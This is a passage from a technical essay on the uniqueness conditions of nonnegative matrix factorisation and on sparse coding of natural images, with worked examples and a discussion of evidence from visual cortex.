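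So the features and codes themselves must contain zeros. Gillis (2012), in *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing*, specifies that for any two features, each must be nonzero at some pixel where the other is zero. If a "nose" feature lies entirely within a "whole face" feature, we can subtract a little of the nose from the face and use more of the nose feature wherever the face is used, without changing any image. Similarly, the codes must use each feature in some image that lacks the other.

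### Donoho and Stodden's theorem

Their theorem concerns pictures of an object with P movable parts, each of which can take A positions. Every position of every part has its own feature, which makes PA features in all. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Every image is a sum of these nonnegative features in nonnegative amounts.
2. Each feature has a private pixel, which it lights and no other feature does.
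3. The collection contains all A^P combinations of positions.

By the theorem, these conditions allow only one cone with PA edges that contains the data and lies in the part of the orthant that the true features span. NMF then recovers the true features, apart from their order and scale.

Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, found that the theorem also requires each part to have more than two positions. With two parts and two positions each, the images can be (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Four single-pixel features generate these images, but the images can again serve as their own features.

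Donoho and Stodden's proof replaces each cone with its dual, the set of directions that have a nonnegative inner product with everything in the cone. Taking duals reverses containment, so if a cone contains the data, its dual lies inside the data's dual. If r − 1 linearly independent images lie on a face of the true cone, they determine that face. If this holds for all r faces, no other cone fits.

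The last step of the printed proof is meant to supply those images, but it fails. With four parts that each have four possible positions, the step needs 15 linearly independent images on each face. The images there span only 12 dimensions, because every image shows each part in exactly one position, which makes many images linear combinations of others.

Counting shows that the conclusion also holds with more than two positions. Four parts with four positions each give 16 private pixels and 256 images. Each image lights four private pixels, which makes 1,024 lit pixels across all the images. A feature can't light a pixel in an image where that pixel should be dark, because nothing can subtract the excess. A feature with one private pixel can therefore appear only in the 64 images that show its position, so it covers 64 of the 1,024. A feature that joins the private pixels of two parts can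 appear only in the 16 images that show both positions, so it covers 32. Joining three or four parts covers even fewer, and two positions of the same part never occur together.

Sixteen features can thus reach 1,024 only if each has a single private pixel and appears in all 64 of its images. This determines the codes, and the restriction to the span of the true features determines the remaining pixels. With two parts in two positions, a single-pixel feature and a joined feature each cover two lit pixels, and this tie allows the second answer in Pan and Doshi-Velez's example.

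### The Swimmer

Donoho and Stodden tested the theorem on Swimmer, a synthetic collection of 256 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image shows a stick figure with a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels. Each limb takes four positions, and the collection includes every combination. Only the torso violates the theorem's conditions, because it never changes. Lee and Seung's code recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several features.

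Pan and Doshi-Velez explain these ghosts. Every image contains exactly one position of each limb. If we add half the torso to all four positions of one arm and the other half to all four positions of one leg, every image still gets one whole torso. Any division of the torso among the four limbs works as long as the shares add up to one, so there are infinitely many exact answers. Adding a seventeenth feature wouldn't fix this, because the torso could still be split between that feature and the limbs. Removing the torso from the images makes the answer unique.

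Photographs of faces are far from meeting these conditions, because every face has both a nose and a mouth, and nobody has photographed every nose with every mouth. So the theorem can't explain why Lee and Seung obtained noses and mouths, or guarantee that another exact or near-exact fit would contain them.

### Sufficiently scattered codes

A much weaker condition grew out of a lemma in the same article. Consider the round cone of points x in r dimensions for which

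$$\sum_k x_k\ \ge\ \sqrt{r-1}\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

The largest round cone centered on the diagonal of the nonnegative orthant in r dimensions just touches every wall of the orthant. Donoho and Stodden proved that the orthant itself is the only cone with r edges that contains this round cone and stays within the orthant. Data can therefore determine a unique cone without reaching its edges.

The codes are *sufficiently scattered* if the cone they generate contains the round cone and also meets a technical condition that excludes some cases where the round cone just touches the boundary of the larger one. In a 2014 paper, Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved that an exact NMF is unique if both the codes and the transposed features are sufficiently scattered. Fu and colleagues include this theorem in their survey.

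With three features, we can scale each code to add up to one and plot it in a triangle. A corner then stands for an image with only one feature, and a side for images that lack one of the three. *Separability* requires an image at every corner, while sufficient scattering only requires the codes to surround the circle inscribed in the triangle. In the example of Laurberg and colleagues, the six codes surround the circle with room to spare when α is below 0.5. At 0.5 they only just contain it, and the solution is no longer unique.

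The condition requires each feature to be absent from at least r − 1 images and to have at least r − 1 dark pixels. Fu and colleagues consider this fairly mild, and report that random matrices with that many zeros per feature nearly always satisfy the condition. The number of items also matters. In *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, Gillis and Luce (2024) generated random codes with only five items per feature, and many failed the condition even when each item used very few features.

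### Choosing the tightest cone

Many real features have no zeros. A mineral, for instance, may reflect some light at every wavelength, and then plain NMF cannot have a unique solution. For such data, Craig proposed in 1994 to choose the tightest cone that contains the data. *Minimum-volume NMF* does this by minimising det(DᵀD), which measures the volume that the features enclose, while requiring each item's codes to add up to one.

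Fu and colleagues describe the 2015 guarantee that the minimum-volume solution is the true one if the codes are sufficiently scattered and the features are linearly independent. The features may be dense or even contain negative numbers, so this is really a result about semi-NMF. Dorrell and colleagues have since derived a condition for semi-NMF that is both necessary and sufficient.

In the two-image example, minimum-volume NMF returns the images themselves rather than the bars. When the bars are scaled to (4, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 4) so that the codes add up to one, their det(DᵀD) is 1,024, against 256 for the images. The images are the right parts if the photographs show a room lit by one of two lamps. If they show two window panes of varying brightness, the bars are the right parts, and the method misses them because neither photograph has a dark pane.

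*Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors* (2026) instead maximises the volume of the features, which gives the bars. Its uniqueness theorem requires scattering in the features rather than the codes. The bars and the minimum-volume answer both fit the data perfectly, so the choice depends on whether nearly pure items or nearly private pixels are more plausible. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) has a similar title but maximises the volume of the codes, which without noise is the same as minimising the volume of the features.

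Noise makes uniqueness harder to check. Laurberg and colleagues proved that if an NMF is unique, sufficiently small noise causes only small errors in the factors, but they didn't establish how small the noise must be. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) gave the first proof that minimum-volume NMF is robust to noise. Sufficient scattering alone doesn't guarantee this robustness, because however small the noise, some data satisfy the condition and still have a minimum-volume solution far from the true factors.

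The proof requires the codes to surround a ball larger than the inscribed one. The error in the features then grows no faster than the square root of the noise. The noise the theorem allows falls to zero as the ball shrinks to the inscribed one, and falls steeply as the number of features rises. I expect the theorem to give a useful guarantee for few real datasets with dozens of features.

### When separability holds

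Separability is a stronger assumption than sufficient scattering, but it makes the factorisation easy to compute. NMF is NP-hard in general, whereas Arora and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find a separable factorisation in time polynomial in the size of the matrix and the number of features. They apply the condition to the features, requiring each to have a pixel that no other feature uses. In a collection of documents, each topic must have an *anchor word* that appears in no other topic.

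The private pixels make the problem easy because the codes can be read directly from them. Only one feature lights each private pixel, so the pixel's brightness across the images is that feature's row of Z, up to scale. The rows of all other pixels are nonnegative mixtures of these rows, so an algorithm only has to find the rows of X that are not mixtures of the others, which it can do with a series of linear programs. In the two-image example, the four pixels have the rows (3, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 3). The two distinct rows are the codes, and the corresponding features are the bars.

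Remote sensing researchers usually place the condition on the codes instead. They assume that for each material, some spot on the ground is pure, meaning it contains only that material. The search then runs over the columns of X, and in the example it returns the images. Fu and colleagues describe a fast method for this case, the *successive projection algorithm*. It first scales every column to sum to one and picks the longest, which must be pure. It then removes that column's direction from all the others and repeats until it has picked r columns. It tolerates some noise, but an early mistake affects every later choice.

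These methods return an answer whether or not separability holds. Fu and colleagues warn that there is sometimes a considerable risk that it doesn't.

### Checks on a real factorisation

The easiest check is to look for zeros in the data. An image with a zero pixel lies on the boundary of the nonnegative region, and every candidate cone must touch the boundary there, so data with many zeros usually leave less freedom in choosing the parts. But the number of zeros doesn't prove whether the parts are unique. The example of Laurberg and colleagues has no zeros, yet only one set of parts is possible. The images (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) each contain a zero, but at least two sets are possible, since either the images themselves or the three single pixels can serve as features.

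Looking at the learned factors is more informative. If all of one feature's nonzero pixels are also nonzero in another feature, or if one feature appears only in images that also contain another, the factorisation is not unique. A factorisation that passes this test may still not be unique. The result also depends on the threshold below which a number counts as zero.

A constant background is worth removing before the factorisation, by subtracting each pixel's lowest value across all images from that pixel in every image. On Swimmer this removes exactly the torso. On the two images it removes (1, 1, 1, 1), leaving (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2), for which the bars are the only possible parts. However, if the photographs show the room with two lamps, the same subtraction gives a unique but wrong answer.

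Gillis's preprocessing subtracts from each image a suitable mixture of the other images, which makes the data sparser. Any factorisation of the processed data gives a factorisation of the original data, but the reverse does not always hold. So the method narrows down the possible answers partly by excluding some that fit the original data.

A stricter test is to check whether the codes are sufficiently scattered. This is NP-hard in general, but Gillis and Luce made it practical for small numbers of features. Their program first runs an easy test that the codes must pass to be sufficiently scattered. For each feature, it checks whether the actual codes can be mixed to produce an imaginary item that contains all the other features in equal amounts. If the codes pass, the program looks for the longest vector x whose entries add up to one and whose overlap with every code is nonnegative. The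 codes are sufficiently scattered if the maximum length is 1 and only vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere reach it.

Gillis and Luce applied this check to minimum-volume factorisations of five hyperspectral images, which record a spectrum for every pixel, with three to seven materials each. Three passed, one failed the easy test, and one passed the easy test but failed the full one. Each check took less than 15 seconds, whereas random problems with 20 features often reached the five-minute limit. A pass means that the factorisation is the only minimum-volume factorisation of its reconstruction DZ. It doesn't show that the factorisation is the only one possible for the original noisy data, or that the model was appropriate.

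A failure is harder to interpret, because a factorisation can be unique without being sufficiently scattered. *Structure and Exact Certification of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions* (Wang and Yuan, 2026) gives an algorithm that can, in principle, settle these cases. It checks whether a computed factorisation could use fewer features and whether it is unique, and if it isn't unique, returns a different one. The theory covers both matrices and *tensors* (arrays with three or more indices). The algorithm was tested on 114 small tensors with five components, which the sufficient condition in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) had left undecided. It found that 95 had unique factorisations and produced an alternative for each of the other 19. Half the runs took 0.12 seconds or less, and the longest took 283 seconds. But the upper bound on its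 running time grows very quickly with the number of components, so the algorithm is unlikely to be able to certify the 49 features of the face experiment.

These results also apply to some models with other names. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) proves that an NMF is unique exactly when the corresponding solution of a topic model called probabilistic latent semantic analysis is unique.

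Comparing restarts works on problems of any size. The runs return their features in different orders and at different scales, so the comparison first scales each feature to unit length, then pairs the features one to one to make the total overlap as large as possible. Only runs whose errors are close to the lowest are worth comparing, since the others may have stopped at a poor solution. If two such runs still have clearly different features, the data do not determine the features at that level of error. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the features are unique, because multiplicative updates stop changing as soon as they reach an exact fit, so similar starting points can lead to similar answers even when many others exist.

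Repeating the comparison with fewer features also helps. If r features are enough to represent the data, a factorisation with r + 1 is never unique, because the spare feature can be anything if its coefficient is zero in every image. Spare features with nonzero coefficients can make the codes ambiguous, as the redundant copy of (1, 1, 1, 1) did at rank 3. Disagreement that disappears at a lower rank probably came from spare features.

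Choosing the rank from the singular values of X, as many people do, can give too few features. The Swimmer images span only 13 dimensions, so 13 principal components reproduce them perfectly, but an exact nonnegative factorisation needs at least 16 features, by the count of lit pixels above.

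## Learning a sparse code when the data have both signs

The uniqueness results for NMF rely on zero being a lower limit. Once the data contain negative numbers, as images do after someone subtracts their average brightness, that limit is gone and something else has to choose among the possible features. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), used sparseness. In their method both the features and the codes can have either sign, but each image should need only a few features. (A later variant adds nonnegative codes.)

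### What a code costs

For one image x, the method minimises

$$E=\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k S\!\left(\frac{z_k}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the use of features. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty, and σ sets the scale on which an amount counts as large. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S and got qualitatively similar results with all three.

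The two-pixel input (1, 1) shows how such a penalty selects features. If the features are the single pixels (1, 0) and (0, 1), the code is (1, 1). If they are the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which also have unit length, the code is (1.41, 0). Both codes reproduce the input exactly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The table gives the penalty for each code when λ = σ = 1.

| Charge for an amount x | Single pixels, code (1, 1) | Diagonals, code (1.41, 0) |
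|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute value of x | 2 | 1.41 |
| log(1 + x²) | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| −exp(−x²) | −0.74 | −1.14 |

The sum of squares is the same for the single pixels and the diagonals, but the other three penalties are lower for the diagonals. For the input (1, 0), those three are lower for the single pixels. The absolute values, for example, add up to 1 with the single pixels and 1.41 with the diagonals. Learning therefore turns the features towards the directions in which the inputs cluster.

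Suppose the collection consists of (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in equal numbers. The two pixels are uncorrelated and vary equally, so PCA doesn't distinguish between pairs of perpendicular features, but the diagonals give the sparsest code. If the inputs instead form a round Gaussian cloud, all such pairs give equally sparse codes on average, so sparseness doesn't distinguish between them either.

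Of the three functions, only the absolute value can produce exact zeros. It is equally steep everywhere except at zero, so it can hold a weakly useful feature at zero, but it also shrinks large amounts as much as small ones. The other two are flat at zero, so they make most amounts small but not exactly zero, and they barely shrink very large amounts. They are also not convex, so the code found can depend on where the search starts.

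Minimising E finds the most probable code for an image if the image is DZ plus Gaussian noise and each amount comes independently from a distribution proportional to exp(−S). λ then reflects the noise level. As Olshausen and Field note, |x| corresponds to an exponential distribution on each side of zero, log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution, and −exp(−x²) to a sparse distribution that nobody had used before. All three distributions peak at zero and allow occasional large values.

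Olshausen and Field chose sparseness as a way to make the amounts statistically independent, in line with Barlow's idea of reducing redundancy. The *entropy* of an amount measures, in bits, how unpredictable it is. The separate entropies add up to the entropy of the whole code if the amounts are independent, and to more if they are dependent. So if the code keeps all the information in the image, lowering the separate entropies reduces the dependence. A distribution with most of its values near zero has low entropy for its variance. In 1996, it was a conjecture that natural images allow such a code.

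### From photographs to a dictionary

The first step is whitening, which also gives coarse and fine patterns similar variance. Without it, the slow changes of brightness across a natural scene would dominate the squared error, because they carry most of the variance, and the features would describe little else. Olshausen and Field treat each scene as a sum of waves and multiply the wave with f cycles per picture by

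$$R(f)=f\,e^{-(f/200)^4}.$$

The amplitude of the waves in natural scenes falls roughly as 1/f, so multiplying by f makes it roughly constant across frequencies. The exponential falls from 0.94 at 100 cycles to 0.37 at 200, which suppresses the finest detail, where the square pixel grid creates artefacts. Since R(0) = 0, the filtered scene averages zero and has values of both signs.

The algorithm then cuts a small patch from a filtered scene and finds its code with the features held fixed. In the simplest version, each amount changes at the rate

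$$\dot z_k=(D^\top x)_k-\sum_j (D^\top D)_{kj}\,z_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{z_k}{\sigma}\right)$$

until the code settles. (The formula absorbs a factor of 2 into λ.) The first two terms compare the feature's overlap with the image and its overlap with the current reconstruction, as the multiplicative update for NMF does. The last term pulls the amount towards zero. Every new image needs its own search of this kind, which a sparse autoencoder replaces with a single step.

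After a batch of patches, the algorithm changes the features by

$$\Delta D=\eta\,\big\langle (x-Dz)\,z^\top\big\rangle,$$

where η is the step size and the brackets denote an average over the batch. Each feature moves towards whatever the reconstructions missed, in proportion to how much of that feature the images used.

The lengths of the features must also be controlled, because learning could otherwise reduce the sparsity penalty just by making the features longer and their coefficients smaller. Olshausen and Field gradually adjust each length so that all the coefficients have the same variance, rather than capping the lengths. If a feature's coefficients vary too little, they shorten the feature, which makes its coefficients larger.

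### Overlapping features compete

The method doesn't require perpendicular features, and the dictionary can be overcomplete. Lewicki and Sejnowski's *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* treats an overcomplete dictionary as a probabilistic model in which an input has many possible codes and the prior selects among them.

When λ is very small, the reconstruction is practically exact, so the best code is essentially the exact code whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With a dictionary of the two single pixels and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the input (2, 1) has infinitely many exact codes. The code that uses only the single pixels is (2, 1, 0), and its absolute values add up to 3. The smallest sum is 2.41, from the code (1, 0, 1.41).

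The second entry is zero even though the second pixel is lit. The second feature overlaps with the input by 1, but the diagonal is active at 1.41 and overlaps with that feature by 0.71, which subtracts 1 and leaves zero. For the input (0, 1) the code is (0, 1, 0), so brightening the first pixel from 0 to 2 switches off a feature that doesn't contain that pixel.

No fixed linear filter behaves this way, because the code is a nonlinear function of the image, even though the image is a linear function of the code. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field proposed this competition as an explanation for the mild nonlinearities of cells in visual cortex. The competition also means that you can't tell which images will activate a learned feature by looking at that feature alone, because its activation also depends on the other features in the dictionary.

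### What the method learned from natural scenes

Olshausen and Field first tested whether the algorithm could recover features that they had planted in artificial images. They built one collection from randomly active single pixels, one from randomly active gratings (regular stripes across the whole patch), and one from *Gabor functions*, which are gratings that fade out away from a centre. The Gabor functions overlapped, so no method restricted to perpendicular features could have recovered them. The algorithm started from random features and found the planted ones in all three collections.

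For the main experiment, they used ten 512-by-512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They learned 192 features from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with log(1 + x²) as the sparsity penalty. The dictionary was not overcomplete in the sense used here, because it had fewer features than the 256 pixels in a patch. They updated the features after every 100 patches, and the features were stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

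Nearly all the features were short stripes or edges. Each occupied a small part of the patch (except for some coarse ones), had a definite orientation, and covered a limited range of spatial frequencies. Together they covered the available positions, orientations and scales.

These are also the properties of *simple cells* in primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A simple cell responds to a pattern of light and dark in one small region, its *receptive field*. The learned features matched these cells only roughly in bandwidth and shape. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for simple cells. A later version of the algorithm, which minimises the number of active units rather than their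 total activity, produces a range of shapes closer to that measured in simple cells.

Olshausen and Field also mapped each unit's response to single spots of light, as a physiologist would. The maps resembled the features but were somewhat smaller, because competition makes the units more selective.

Training lowered the average entropy of an amount from 4.6 to 4.0 bits and raised its *kurtosis* from 7 to 20. Kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution and grows as more values lie near zero with a few far out. The reconstruction error was 10 per cent of the variance of the images. The starting kurtosis of 7 came from random features under the same penalty. A sparseness penalty produces fairly sparse codes with almost any dictionary, so sparse codes alone are poor evidence that the features are good.

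### Why PCA misses edges

Olshausen and Field applied PCA to patches from natural scenes and got components that spread across the whole patch. A few of the first components look oriented, but only because they combine a small number of low-frequency waves. Applying PCA to noise with the same amplitude at each frequency as natural images, but with random phases, gave components that looked identical.

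That control shows that PCA cannot use the way waves line up in an image. An edge forms where waves of many frequencies line up, so shifting the waves destroys it. But PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and shifting the waves doesn't change these because they depend only on the waves' strength.

Olshausen and Field illustrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated a new image that matched the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, and the lines did not reappear. When they instead matched the statistics of whole blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, the new image contained local line structure. The sparseness cost can be sensitive to such patterns because it depends on the shape of each amount's distribution as well as its variance.

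### Edges are not object parts

Unlike Lee and Seung's aligned faces, Olshausen and Field's patches came from arbitrary places in photographs of different scenes. A feature must be useful in many patches to become part of the learned code. Short edges recur at the same position, size and angle across these patches, but a particular leaf or branch almost never does. Most objects are also too large to fit in a patch.

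An edge feature is light on one side and dark on the other, and a negative coefficient swaps the two sides. The feature describes a contrast between regions, whereas a part in NMF would be one of the regions. Edge features can also cancel one another where they overlap, which a parts-based representation doesn't allow.

An edge also doesn't identify an object. It may come from a change of paint, a fold in a surface or the outline of something in front of a background, and a single patch often doesn't contain enough information to tell these apart. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, call edges only the first level of invariance in images. They expected that handling shifts, rotations and changes of size and lighting would require nonlinear methods.

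### The same edges from independence

Bell and Sejnowski obtained their edges with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for a matrix of filters W whose outputs u = Wx are statistically independent, so that knowing one output gives no information about the others. They used 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes, and learned 144 filters, as many as there are pixels in a patch. D is therefore the inverse of W, and each patch has exactly one code, so features do not compete to represent it.

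Making the outputs uncorrelated does not determine W. If one set of filters gives uncorrelated outputs with equal variances, then so does any rotation of it. PCA with rescaled outputs is one solution. Another is the whitening that changes the images as little as possible, in which each filter responds to one pixel and its surroundings. This is the same mixing ambiguity as before, now limited to rotations, and requiring independent outputs is one way to choose a rotation.

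The algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function and maximises the joint entropy of the transformed outputs. Bell and Sejnowski explain that this finds independent components when the components' distributions are peaked with long tails. Choosing this function therefore amounts to assuming sparseness, which helps explain why the results resemble those of Olshausen and Field.

Most of the filters were localised and oriented. Their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.0, compared with 3.7 for PCA and 4.5 for whitening alone. The features, unlike the filters, were oriented but not localised. When Bell and Sejnowski ran the same algorithm on the images that Olshausen had filtered, the features became localised and covered several scales, much like those of 1996. They attribute part of the difference to how the images were prepared. A few of the filters they learned from whitened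 patches were small checkerboards, a pattern that Mairal and colleagues also found in their k-means results and suspected whitening had caused.

Unlike this form of ICA, sparse coding can use an overcomplete dictionary and can ignore directions in which the images hardly vary. But ICA aims at independence directly, whereas sparse coding doesn't even require the amounts to be uncorrelated.

### How much the edges save

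If edge features are an efficient code, they should reduce redundancy much more than features that only remove correlations. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) measured the difference in *Natural Image Coding in V1*. Their main measure of redundancy was the sum of the entropies of the individual amounts minus the entropy of the whole code, which is zero when the amounts are independent. As a baseline, they whitened the images and applied a random rotation, which gives features with no recognisable structure.

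On greyscale patches of 7 by 7 pixels, the random features removed about 3.13 bits of redundancy per dimension. ICA removed only 0.08 bits more, an improvement of 2.4 per cent. The improvement was 3.2 per cent for colour images, and larger patches made little difference.

In a second test, Eichhorn and colleagues rounded the codes and compared how many bits each method needed for a given error in the reconstructed pixels. PCA did best, using up to one bit less per coefficient than ICA. Its features are perpendicular and of equal length, which keeps the rounding errors from growing when the features are added.

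A third result gives reason to doubt the model behind ICA. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a distribution with two parameters, which describes how the overall strength of a whitened patch varies and treats every direction as equally likely, so no set of perpendicular features has an advantage over another. Yet this model improved on the random baseline by 0.29 bits per dimension on greyscale patches, compared with 0.09 for ICA.

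The likely reason is that patches differ in contrast. A patch of clear sky has small amounts of nearly every feature, and a patch of bark has large amounts of many, so the amounts rise and fall together. Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed this dependence by shuffling each ICA amount separately across the patches. Shuffling independent amounts would have made no difference, but when they converted the shuffled codes to the random features, the distributions lost the sharp peaks seen in real images and became almost Gaussian. The independent prior in the sparse-coding objective is therefore wrong for natural images, although it still leads to edges.

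Earlier estimates were higher. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) reported that learned features improved on traditional ones by 15 to 20 per cent. Eichhorn and colleagues object that the images in that comparison had already been filtered, which removes much of the correlation and makes the remaining gain look larger. They could not explain why another group, using the same colour images as they did, had found an advantage of more than 100 per cent.

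Their measurements don't cover overcomplete sparse coding with a noise term, which they expect to fit about as well as the two-parameter model or better. They accept that dependences beyond simple correlation matter for perception. *Divisive normalisation*, in which each neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of others, seems to capture more of these dependences. *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* (2013) likewise describes linear receptive fields as having little effect on them and normalisation as reducing them. In preliminary work by Eichhorn and colleagues, normalisation and oriented filters together improved the code by about 10 per cent, and normalisation alone did only 2 per cent worse.

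These methods consistently learn edges, even though the coding advantage that favors edges is small. A dictionary learned from other data may also show a clear, repeatable pattern without making the code much more efficient.

### Does visual cortex use a sparse code?

Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are together enough to explain the main spatial properties of simple cells. Sparseness may not be necessary, though, since Dorrell and colleagues point out that Gabor-like filters also appear in convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. They add that nobody knows under what conditions sparse coding produces such filters. The tests with planted features show that sparse coding can recover sparse causes when these exist, but nobody has yet proved a theorem about which properties of natural images lead to edges. Dorrell and colleagues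 suggest that rewriting related problems in terms of the similarities between codes, which makes the problems convex, might help to find one.

Neurons' responses test the 1997 account better than the shapes of their receptive fields do. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) trained three networks on a million patches: a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with a fixed nonlinearity for each unit, and a sparse-coding network, whose units compete with one another. All three learned oriented, Gabor-like filters, but the sparse-coding network's units responded to a narrower range of orientations. Some neurons in monkey V1 appear to be more selective than the networks without competition can be. This supports the 1997 account, though other nonlinear mechanisms could also sharpen responses. In *Computations that sustain neural feature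 selectivity across processing stages* (2025), for example, models of visual neurons that included quadratic terms gave sparser responses than models without them in nearly every brain region examined.

Whether activity in V1 is sparse depends on the measure. For *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques and recorded about 1,000 neurons in each, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. On average, each image drove only about 0.5 per cent of the neurons above half their peak response.

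That is very sparse, but the threshold is high. A neuron with exponentially distributed responses would exceed half its peak for only about 2 per cent of 2,250 images. Tang and colleagues also tested how much information the strong responses carry. Using all the responses from the first monkey, a decoder picked the correct image 54 per cent of the time, compared with 0.04 per cent by chance. When all but the strongest 0.5 per cent of responses were set to zero, it was still correct 28 per cent of the time. The weaker responses matter too, since getting close to the full 54 per cent required the strongest 40 per cent of responses.

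The newest evidence is more mixed. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded the electrical activity of 453 macaque V1 neurons, trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, and ran 1.2 million images through it. The neurons ranged continuously from very sparse to not sparse at all. Many of the less sparse ones fired steadily even when the monkey saw a plain grey screen, so an image could lower their activity as well as raise it.

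These neurons resemble signed codes in that respect, but only to a limited extent. In a linear model, swapping light and dark in the image that most excites a unit gives the image that most suppresses it. Karantzas and colleagues found that the neurons' exciting and suppressing images also differed in orientation, spatial frequency and texture. Most of this analysis relies on predicted responses, although their sparseness correlated with that of the recorded responses (r = 0.54 in V1).

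The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Tang and colleagues imaged one superficial layer and counted only strong increases, whereas Karantzas and colleagues' electrodes sampled neurons at various depths. Karantzas and colleagues also stress that one neuron may respond to many images even though only a small share of the population responds strongly to each image. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (2011) notes that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse activity must be to count as a sparse code. This remains a problem for testing the theory.

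V1 responses become sparser when an image covers more of the visual field. They were sparser during active viewing than when images were flashed, according to *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022).

Berkes and colleagues found that activity in the V1 of young ferrets watching natural films became less sparse as the animals matured. This seemed a clear objection to the idea that V1 learns a sparse code, because one would expect such learning to make activity sparser. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that sparseness can rise or fall during learning, depending on the starting point.

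They ran Olshausen and Field's program twice, changing only the initial length of the random features. With long features, small amounts were enough to describe an image, and the codes became sparser with training. Short features required large amounts, which the penalty discouraged, so many units were nearly silent at first and became more active as the features grew. Zylberberg and DeWeese's spiking model could also become more or less sparse during training, and it learned realistic receptive fields in both cases. The ferret data therefore don't rule out sparse coding, but a trend in sparseness during learning can't confirm it either.

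Olshausen and Field were cautious about how much anyone understood of V1. Their 2005 review *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* grew out of a chapter that, according to Olshausen's list of publications, was about what "the other 85%" of V1 was doing. They identified five problems. Electrode recordings are biased toward large, active neurons. Experimenters favour simple stimuli such as bars and gratings. Theories are also biased, neurons depend on one another and on context, and models that work in the laboratory predict responses to natural scenes poorly. In *What I think the other 85% is doing*, Olshausen proposed that much of the unexplained activity is inference, in which recurrent connections combine an ambiguous image with prior beliefs about the world. Searching for a sparse code is a small example of such inference.

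Later studies addressed some of these problems. In *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies* (2013), Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues recorded many neurons at once across the layers of cat V1, partly to avoid selecting the most responsive cells. They found that a sparse-coding model reproduced statistics of the population's activity. However, the features may need to be more complex than edges. Tang and colleagues found neurons that preferred particular curves, such as the lower rim of a cat's eye. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019) reported that models built on more complex sparse-code features predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons much better than models built on Gabor functions, especially for neurons known to prefer complex patterns.

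## Setting how sparse the parts should be

NMF makes features and codes sparse only as a side effect, so the data determine how sparse they become. The features were sparse enough to show parts such as noses and mouths when NMF was applied to Lee and Seung's aligned faces, but they aren't sparse enough to show parts on some other collections.

One of these, the ORL database, contains ten photographs each of 40 people. In *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation* (2001), Li, Hou and colleagues ran NMF on it and got features that cover the whole face. They attributed this mainly to the ORL faces being less well aligned than those in Lee and Seung's collection, known as CBCL. Hoyer repeated the experiment in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004) and also got whole faces from ORL, but got parts from CBCL.

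Later results show the same split, though they don't isolate alignment as the cause. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) used 49 features and obtained fairly local NMF features from the CBCL faces and from 2,414 Extended Yale B faces. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2016) learned 100 features from 300 ORL faces, and most covered the whole face. It had only three faces per feature, compared with about 50 in the other two cases, so training did much less to favor features that were useful in many faces.

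Li and colleagues' remedy, *local NMF*, adds terms to the objective that favour features at right angles to one another. Two nonnegative features can be at right angles only if no pixel is nonzero in both, so these terms push the features into separate regions of the image. Hoyer confirmed that local NMF gives local features on ORL, but noted that the user can't choose how sparse they are.

### A penalty on the codes

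Hoyer proposed two ways to control sparseness. The first, from *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002), combines NMF with the sparse-coding penalty. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert X-DZ\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k,j} Z_{kj}$$

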